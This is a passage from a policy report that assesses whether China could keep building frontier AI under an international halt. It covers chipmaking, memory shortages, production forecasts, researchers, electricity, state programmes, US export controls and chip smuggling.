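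EUV attracts more attention but is much further off. In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source with an output of just over 15 watts. The company says 90% of the components are Chinese and the light source will be ready for commercial use in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* noted that the company exhibited the device without switching it on, and that the company probably measures power where the light is produced, before losses on the way to the wafer. ASML's first demonstration equipment had about 10 watts in 2007, and by 2013 its supplier Cymer had reached only about 40. An EUV machine also needs mirrors, precise moving stages and much else.

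Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026). The experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a commercially viable machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that the announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. Epoch also expects SMIC to remain at the 5-to-7-nanometre level until at least 2030.

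Working DUV machines would be more useful to a holdout than an EUV prototype, because SMIC could keep using them to make its current chips. EUV would matter later, if the halt lasted long enough for Chinese engineers to build a reliable machine.

### The shortage of memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies data to the processor, currently limits Chinese AI chip production more than processors do. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM but has not said who makes it.

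For the past two years, Huawei has relied on stockpiles of foreign parts. Patel and colleagues estimated that it had obtained 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Huawei placed the orders through Sophgo, another Chinese company. Chinese buyers also acquired about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, and Epoch expects the foreign HBM to run out by the end of the year.

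Samsung delivered about seven million of those memory stacks to Chinese buyers in the month between Washington's announcement of new controls in December 2024 and the date they took effect. That was enough memory for 875,000 of Huawei's best chips at the time. Chinese buyers would probably rush to stockpile in the same way before a cutoff under a halt.

The main hope for a Chinese replacement is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary computer memory. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that it was making small quantities of an advanced memory called HBM3E. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, which carried a Reuters report, put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, so CXMT would need almost three times as many wafers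 to make the same amount of usable memory. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT planned to start limited production anyway because Chinese chip designers were short of memory. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had already raised their prices by 20% to 50%. Mass production might follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

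CXMT can afford to expand. It made a profit of 54.4 billion yuan on revenue of 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter, and raised 66.6 billion yuan by selling shares in July, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Morgan Stanley thinks CXMT could process 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15% of the world's DRAM capacity. Patel and colleagues had expected it to reach 490,000 only in 2030. Most of this capacity will go to ordinary DRAM, but CXMT can convert some to HBM as it learns to stack the dies and acquires the right tools.

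Huawei has designed around the shortage. About half of its 2026 chips are the 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones. CXMT can make plenty of this memory, but the 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei built it for the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but moves relatively little data. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for training leading models with current methods. The 950PR could still help a training project indirectly by taking over routine work from better chips.

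### Packaging and linking the chips

Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, is a relative strength for China, because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience in it. Huawei will depend heavily on packaging to improve its chips. Huawei plans to quadruple their performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process will probably fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. A bigger package is more likely to contain a fault, and each failure wastes more good silicon and memory.

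From 2030, Huawei hopes to stack processor dies as well, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This would put more transistors into each package without better lithography. Huawei is starting with phone processors, which are small and produce little heat. In Epoch's example, even if bonding never failed, half of stacks of two phone dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of two 800 mm² dies would. Manufacturers can reduce these losses by testing dies before joining them.

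China can still import many of the machines for this work. Export controls do not cover the main bonding and alignment tools, which come from foreign companies such as EV Group and Besi. Countries in a halt could restrict these tools, but Chinese companies have begun to make substitutes. The equipment maker Naura unveiled a bonding machine in March 2026.

Huawei also compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. It plans to ship a system of up to 8,192 Ascend 950s by the end of 2026, whereas Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips. The links between distant chips are slower, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work close together. If each chip has half the performance of an H100 and runs at 40% utilisation, one system could perform about 1.4×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is 14 times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Huawei could build such a system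 mostly or entirely from Chinese parts once CXMT can supply the memory.

### Why forecasts differ

Published estimates of Huawei's output range from a few hundred thousand to several million chips a year. They differ mostly because forecasters make different assumptions about memory.

| Forecast | Year | Memory available | Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | Mostly foreign stockpile | 805,000 chips |
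| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 chips |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | No shortage | Over 5 million chips |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | All sources | 1.5 million chips (880,000 H100-equivalents) |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Chinese HBM only | 240,000 chips (about 120,000 H100-equivalents) |
| Epoch AI | 2028 | Chinese HBM only | About 1 million H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | Chinese HBM, very rapid growth | 12–18 million H100-equivalents |

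SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's processors would be enough for over five million chips if memory were unlimited. SemiAnalysis and Epoch nearly agree when both assume that Huawei has only Chinese HBM in 2026. But Epoch took its estimates of CXMT's HBM capacity from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. If Downing is right that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, even the estimate of 240,000 chips may be too high.

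SemiAnalysis also expected Huawei's total output to fall in 2026 unless it found more foreign HBM, but Epoch now expects it to almost double. Half of the output Epoch projects is the 950PR, which needs no HBM, and most of the rest uses leftover or smuggled foreign memory. Huawei avoided the predicted fall by making a less capable chip, which it can do again, and by using up its memory reserves, which it can't.

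Even past production is uncertain. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2024 output at 507,000 chips, while Blablová and Rahman cited reports of 200,000. Epoch's estimate for 2026 matches Huawei's expectation, as reported by the Wall Street Journal, but Epoch calls the part of its estimate that covers smuggling highly speculative.

Epoch breaks down the difference between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM as follows:

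output gap = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese chipmakers and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. Memory is now the main limit on Chinese production. By 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to shrink to 11 times and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would make its output about 100 times as large. By 2030, the main limit will probably be the processors, which SMIC cannot make much denser without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

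SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a similar shift across the industry. He told reporters in November that supply and demand for AI memory might roughly balance after mid-2028, but that processors could remain scarce. Epoch's forecast could be wrong if SMIC gives too little capacity to AI chips, or if CXMT fails to raise its yields and memory remains the bottleneck.

These comparisons with Nvidia would matter less under a halt, because the computing power a dangerous system needs does not depend on Nvidia's sales. A million H100-equivalents is about 1% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but it is more than the lower estimate of what Chinese companies owned in total at the end of 2025.

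### Carrying on without imports

If all foreign supplies stopped at the end of 2026, China would have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, though nearly a quarter of that computing power would be in 950PRs. If its factories also stopped and the chips wore out evenly over five years, it would have 640,000 left after three years. For about four and a half years, it would have at least 145,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days. Owners might make the chips last longer by running them more gently and using broken ones for spare parts.

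If the factories kept working, the stock would eventually settle at

stock = yearly output × years each chip lasts

The table applies this to Epoch's estimates for Huawei, again assuming that chips last five years. The last column shows how much computation the whole stock could do in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

| Yearly output stays at | H100-equivalents made per year | Eventual stock | Training capacity in 100 days |
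|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 level, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 600,000 | 2.1×10²⁷ FLOP (4 Grok 4 runs) |
| 2028 level, Chinese HBM only | 1 million | 5 million | 1.7×10²⁸ FLOP (35 runs) |
| Optimistic 2030 level | 12–18 million | 60–90 million | 2–3×10²⁹ FLOP (400–600 runs) |

Even if production never improved, China could support a project on the scale of Grok 4 for as long as its factories lasted. Enough capacity for four runs also leaves room for experiments, but not much for the rest of the economy. Other chip designers would add somewhat to the total, since Epoch assumes Huawei receives only 65% to 75% of CXMT's HBM.

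China would need more chips to match the best American models if, at the time of the halt, those models had taken ten times as much compute as Grok 4. One 100-day run would then need about 1.45 million H100-equivalents. At the end of 2026, China could just manage this with almost all its chips. Later, at the lowest production level in the table, the run would take about eight months and China's whole stock. At the 2028 production level, China could do it in 100 days with less than a third of its chips.

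None of Epoch's forecasts assumes a complete embargo. China's ability to expand production under one is much less certain than its ability to maintain it. CXMT bought several years' worth of tools in 2024, and as of 2025 it could still get important HBM equipment from Japanese suppliers. SMIC had stockpiled tools too. These reserves would probably keep existing production lines running for some years, although a shortage of one specialised part or chemical could stop a line much sooner. Expanding to the 2028 level would take more tools than CXMT now has for HBM, and the 2030 scenario assumes that China as a whole increases its HBM capacity 18-fold in four years. Under an embargo, Chinese toolmakers would have to supply most of the equipment for this expansion.

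China could therefore probably sustain a project at the 2025 frontier for five years or more without imports, and indefinitely if it learned to maintain and replace its DUV machines and memory tools. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to reach the dangerous level, but the difference between the first two rows of the table can be expressed as a delay. Five million H100-equivalents is about eight times as many as 600,000. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, China would reach the same capability less than two years later with the smaller stock than with the larger one. At the slower rate of 1.5-fold, the delay would be about five years.

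## China's researchers, electricity and state programmes

An embargo could deprive Chinese developers of chips, but not of the researchers who already live in China or the electricity generated there. China has enough of both for a frontier project. Its government also has money to spend on AI and a great deal of power over the companies that develop it, so what they build depends largely on what the government wants.

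### Researchers

About half the researchers who presented work in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019. Nine of the ten universities with the most former undergraduates at the conference were Chinese. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported that the share of researchers with Chinese degrees who stayed in the country more than doubled between 2019 and 2025. At a global AI conference covered by The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), mainland China accounted for more than 42% of the papers and the United States for about 32%.

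Conference papers are a rough guide, because few of their authors have trained anything close to a frontier model. DeepSeek's staff have trained such models, and Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's main papers. Their first study, in 2025, covered 223 authors of five papers. The June 2026 update covers 356 authors of seven, including the paper on V4, the model that CAISI placed about eight months behind the frontier. Johnston and Zegart found affiliations for 271 of the authors, and 145 of these (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

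If the other 85 authors had similar careers, about 190 of the 356 would have no foreign experience. That is probably enough people to run a project at DeepSeek's level, since, according to Qian, the whole company had only a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have their own teams, so the national total must be much higher.

Foreign experience is more common among DeepSeek's senior people. Thirty-one researchers co-wrote all seven papers, and only ten of them are known to have spent their careers entirely in China. The 80 authors who had worked or studied in the United States were also the most cited. But most of those 80 are now in China, and a halt would not remove the knowledge they gained abroad.

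It is harder to predict what Chinese researchers still in the United States would do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) updated data on a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Of the 100 who came from China and worked at American institutions, 87 still did in 2025. Qian attributes America's pull to its plentiful compute, the chance to work at the frontier and salaries about eight times what Chinese companies pay.

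A halt that left China out would give Chinese researchers less reason to stay in the United States, because American companies could no longer offer frontier work. Researchers of Chinese origin make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States, so a Chinese project could become considerably stronger if even a small fraction of them returned. The draft treaties forbid members' citizens to help with banned research abroad, but this would not bind Chinese citizens who went home. The coalition would need to give them a reason to stay, such as well-paid work on AI safety.

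Beijing is already trying to keep its researchers from leaving. By May, some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The authorities choose people for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority. By September, some executives' spouses and children needed approval too, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that separate rules, which took effect on 15 September, allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security.

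These limits would make it hard for a coalition to weaken a Chinese project by hiring away its staff. They could also backfire, since ambitious engineers might go abroad early in their careers, before Beijing considers them important enough to stop.

### Electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. It also adds several times as much generating capacity each year, although most of the new capacity is wind and solar, which do not run around the clock. Qian points out that China still produces less electricity per person than the United States and that its industry uses almost two-thirds of the total.

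Even so, a holdout project would use only a small part of the supply. Suppose that an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, and that Chinese chips need three times as much power to do the same work. Repeating Grok 4's training run on 145,000 H100-equivalents would then take about 600 megawatts, roughly the output of one large coal-fired generating unit. The stock of five million H100-equivalents that China might eventually sustain at Epoch's 2028 production level would use

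5 million × 4.2 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 184 terawatt-hours a year

China generates roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, so this would be less than 2% of its output.

The extra power is also affordable. On these assumptions, an H100 uses about 61,000 kilowatt-hours over five years, which costs $4,900 at eight cents each. Doing the same work on the less efficient Chinese chips would add about $9,800 to the electricity bill, less than a third of an H100's purchase price. The added cost would be lower if power in China were cheaper.

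Cheap electricity can therefore make up for most of the running cost of an inefficient chip, but not for a shortage of chips. Qian concludes that China's power surplus matters little while advanced chips and memory are so scarce, and a halt that cut off foreign supplies would make them scarcer. Plentiful power would be most useful much later, if Chinese factories could make inefficient chips in very large numbers.

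### What the state pays for

China's "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 is a plan for AI adoption. According to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, its targets are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and to be everywhere by 2035. The initiative also calls for companies that build their operations around AI from the start, and for AI models for scientific research.

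The five-year plan adopted in March 2026 encourages work on AI agents, robots and groups of AI systems that cooperate. It also calls for developers to improve both general-purpose models and models for particular industries. The plan treats AGI as a separate goal, but the term does not appear in its executive summary, according to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

The largest confirmed sum of state money has gone to chips. The third national chip fund raised $47 billion from the government and state banks in 2024, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pekin pompuje miliardy w AI. Powstaje nowy technologiczny czempion*. It invests in chip factories, memory makers and suppliers of chipmaking equipment, the industries China would depend on most if it refused to join a halt and faced an embargo. In May 2026 the fund was also negotiating to invest in DeepSeek, which would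 be its first investment outside hardware.

DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion the following month from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. This investment has not so far given the state control of the company. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control by leading the round himself.

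A separate state fund has $8.2 billion for AI start-ups, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). The government is also building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool the capacity of public and private data centres. A related network of supercomputers, SCNet, began running an automated system for scientific research in December 2025. It links more than 30 institutions and has over 1,000 users, according to Mondo's *Kinezi pustili u rad AI megamrežu i pretekli Ameriku*. The system breaks a request into tasks, finds computers to run them and writes up the results, so it assists scientists with research more than it trains frontier models.

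According to a Chinese trade report from June, summarised in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), the government plans to invest 2 trillion yuan (almost $300 billion) in national AI computing infrastructure and require 80% domestic sourcing. That would be more than six times the chip fund, but the claim rests on a single report. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026 alone, according to Brookings.

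State-backed laboratories do some of the research most relevant to superintelligence. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries, works on agents with human-like mental abilities. The Shanghai Innovation Institute claimed in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute also feeds records of the system's work back into training, a modest form of recursive self-improvement.

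### Is there a state superintelligence project?

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the strongest claim that China has a central project. It argues that AGI is a top priority of an increasingly centralised planning system, and that Beijing pursues breakthroughs and everyday uses together. It cites the 2017 national AI plan, a 2018 speech by Xi on venturing into AI's "uncharted zones", and AGI programmes in Beijing, Shanghai and Anhui province. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. CSET also describes AGI as a goal of the national government.

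Part of this case depends on translation. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. Qian thinks it was safe to read the term that way in 2017, but not in the 2026 plan, which lists AGI and general-purpose models separately. The Jamestown Foundation is therefore right that AGI has entered national policy, but its evidence for a commitment going back to 2017 is weak. The local programmes it describes include competitions with hundreds of teams, which is unusual for a centralised project.

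Most of the other analysts find that policy favours applications. RAND reports that Beijing wants a $100 billion AI industry by 2030 that adds more than $1 trillion of value to other industries. AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, also found Chinese policymakers far more concerned with getting AI into wide use soon than with AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced it should come before everything else. She thinks the push for AGI comes from scientists and companies, who present their research in terms of the government's goals. Many of them expect AGI to require robots that learn from the physical world, which would take longer than automating AI research with software.

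Official language is a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories can do. The Wire China published Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument that China is not racing, but it has also published a warning against inferring too much from Beijing's interest in deployment. Qian gives the example of MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial. In February 2026, MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. A country whose companies use AI to develop AI could get quite close to superintelligence without a government project.

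None of these sources offers evidence of a secret programme. The Jamestown Foundation relies on published documents, which can show a policy but not a hidden programme. Some evidence also weighs against a large secret effort. The 31 core DeepSeek researchers were still signing the company's papers in April 2026, and a government starting a crash programme would probably want them to stop publishing. Zhipu's reported chip shortage is weaker evidence, because a secret project could be using the chips. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about a tenth of the chips that Chinese companies might own at the end of 2026. Beijing could set that many aside, but other developers would probably notice.

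A small programme would be much harder to rule out, and secrecy may increase. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers a future where a very capable Chinese model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) cite July press reports that officials were considering limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones. But company leaders told them that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing.

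In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers take it as the journal's own view. But it shows that Party writers can discuss the danger openly, which would be strange if the leadership had already committed to building superintelligence as fast as possible.

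### Starting a project, or stopping one

Beijing could change its approach quickly. It has stakes in leading companies, a network for pooling computers and a list of the AI specialists it considers most important. It could order companies to lend their chips and staff to one programme and give that programme priority for electricity. It could presumably make Alibaba share a data centre, since it forced Meta to undo its completed $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.

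A national project would take longer to build than to order. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. Beijing cannot requisition those chips, and an embargo could cut off access to them. A national project would have to rely on the chips inside China, which RAND finds the state already allocates inefficiently. Putting one agency in charge might reduce the waste, or it might spread that agency's mistakes across the whole project.

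The same powers would let Beijing enforce a halt at home. It could close the largest clusters, refuse them electricity and forbid the people on its travel list to work on banned research. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers treat safety mainly as obeying government rules, so most would probably comply with a clear order.

Local governments might be less reliable. They give favoured AI companies offices, some compute and access to officials, and their leaders' careers depend on jobs, growth, innovation and social stability. The Emerging Technology Observatory cites another trade report that local governments and companies had gamed the permit system for silicon carbide, a material used in power electronics. A city that wanted to protect its best-known AI company could do the same with permits for data centres. It could hardly hide 100,000 chips from Beijing, but it might overlook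 the few hundred needed to exceed the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

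## Whether export controls alone could keep China below a dangerous level

China has the engineers and the electricity for a frontier project, so chips are the easiest input for other countries to withhold. The United States has withheld the best ones since 2022. If these controls could keep China below the dangerous level for as long as a halt lasted, the halt would not need China's agreement.

### What the controls cover

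American export controls on AI hardware cover advanced chips and the servers built around them, high-bandwidth memory, and the machines and parts used in chip factories. Since November 2026, they have also covered large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC needs a US licence to send an advanced AI chip from Taiwan to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licences.

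Washington has changed course repeatedly. In October 2022 it began to require licences for the most powerful chips, and a year later it tightened the rules to limit China's ability to buy or make chips that BIS considered critical for military advantage. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) further limited computing hardware and chipmaking tools. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration also restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. In November it restricted rented computing power, and days later it blacklisted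 Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the lack of a permanent legal framework among the gaps in the export control system. Most of these changes to the controls needed only an executive branch decision, so a later administration could undo them just as quickly. A halt would need the controls to stay in place through several presidencies.

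### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) presented its new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around shipment limits by renting chips in third countries. Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know that the centre gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). Restricted companies are those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

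TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it works with. For an H100 at 16-bit precision, this gives

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP per chip

12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) rounds this to 750 H100s or H200s. The threshold is strict by the standards of trade policy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Biden's rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But 758 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. That is close to the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and more than twice the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

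The threshold applies to the total computing power that all restricted companies receive at one data centre, or at several that share work as a single system, rather than to each customer separately. A Chinese developer that was the only restricted customer at each of ten unconnected data centres might therefore rent 700 H100s at each without triggering the rule. It would have trouble using all the chips for one training run, but it could use them for experiments or to serve its users.

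Exporters have to find out whom a data centre serves. If the operator cannot or will not tell them, they must resolve the doubt before shipping, according to National Law Review (2026). The rule also covers access through an intermediary, as well as installed chips whose owner starts renting them to restricted companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule applies when a data centre trains models for restricted companies, so a Chinese developer could not avoid it by paying a foreign company to do the training. The rule exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, if the exporter reports it.

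Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their purpose, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States or with an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. BIS may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

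Data centres that were already renting more computing power than the threshold to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. It is unclear whether BIS has the authority to require this. BIS used to advise that selling computing power as a service was outside its authority, since the seller ships nothing to the customer. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it this authority and has passed the House of Representatives but is not law. BIS now argues that a change in how a data centre uses its chips counts as a "transfer", which it can already regulate. WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that existing law supports the whole rule, and point out that BIS has not identified which prohibition an operator would break by continuing without a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote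 Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental deals contestable.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman immediately called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, and the commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

### How much gets through

Smuggling has brought more American computing power into China than licensed sales have in 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of these arrived in 2025. Epoch used two methods. The first added up the chips that indictments and journalists had described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for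 false allegations and undiscovered cases, giving a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by what each probably sold, giving a median of 700,000.

The weakest part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Other evidence at least supports the scale of the estimate. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In September Epoch AI found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to a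 Senate committee on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's restricted chips into China.

Enforcement has been slow. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and Nvidia put it on a no-sale list in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not blacklist the company until 23 November 2026, according to Raj in *Explained*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, Global News reported. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, complained that the listing omitted a designation that would have extended it to chips made abroad. However, a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

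Licensed chip sales to China have been far smaller than US policy allowed. Under the January policy, Nvidia could ship China up to half as many H200s as it sold to American customers for domestic use, after independent testing and a 25% tariff. US officials approved ten Chinese buyers. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and other chips of that generation, which would be about 77,000 chips at the 2025 price of an H100. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Forecasts from early 2026 that H200s would supply most of China's new computing power are therefore obsolete.

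According to Reuters reporting carried in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), about 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong in November, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At 2025 prices they would have cost nearly eight times the quarter's sales, so either most of them were sold earlier or the number is too high. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. If the report is right, Beijing could add about 600,000 H100-equivalents to the mainland's stock by letting the chips in. US export law already treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law they have already been exported there.

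Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese customers rent abroad. The providers do not publish the total, and until the new rule, customers faced no cap even on chips too advanced to ship to China, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* A forecast by the investment bank Jefferies gives a loose upper bound on what Chinese companies would have rented. Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, that would buy 2.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, more than all the chips inside China. The bound is loose because some of the lost sales would have served other customers in the five countries.

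Stockpiled parts are nearly exhausted. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 430,000 chips in 2026 with foreign memory that it hoarded or smuggled earlier, and another 80,000 with newly smuggled memory. Together, these chips account for roughly 385,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents for the year. Memory smuggling could matter much more later. Epoch calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. That is reassuring in a commercial race, but during a halt it would mean Huawei made about 11 million H100-equivalents a year, compared with one million without smuggling.

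| Source | H100-equivalents | What could a coalition still do? |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, to end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | Stop new shipments but not recover old ones |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000, if the report is right | Very little |
| Huawei's 2026 chips with foreign memory | About 385,000 | Stop further memory |
| Licensed chips, August to October 2026 | About 77,000 | Stop new licences |
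| Rented computing power abroad | Unknown, perhaps millions | Cut it off within days |

Rental is probably the largest of these sources and the easiest to stop, because a data-centre owner can close an account overnight, while a smuggled chip can run for years. Chinese companies now do much of their frontier training on rented machines, so a coalition that included the host countries could set them back sharply on the first day of a halt, leaving them with only the chips in China. Legal purchases and Huawei's output come to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips raises the total to about 2.3 million.

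### How long a shortage of chips lasts

The earlier, simple model of denial assumed that China never gained another chip. China's factories can make more, so the model must also include growth in the number of chips. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra chips, so a method that halves the compute needed for a task is equivalent to doubling the number of chips. Let *F* be the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level, divided by the effective compute of the largest training run China could do today.

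If the chip stock grows by a factor *g* each year and methods improve by a factor *a*, effective compute grows by *g* × *a*. After *t* years it is (*g* × *a*)ᵗ times its starting level. China reaches the dangerous level when this equals *F*, so

years = ln *F* / ln(*g* × *a*)

For *F* = 100, the answer is ln 100 / ln 1.5 = 4.61 / 0.405, or 11.4 years, if the stock stays flat and methods improve 1.5-fold a year. If each year the stock grows 1.5-fold and methods improve threefold, it is 4.61 / 1.50, or 3.1 years.

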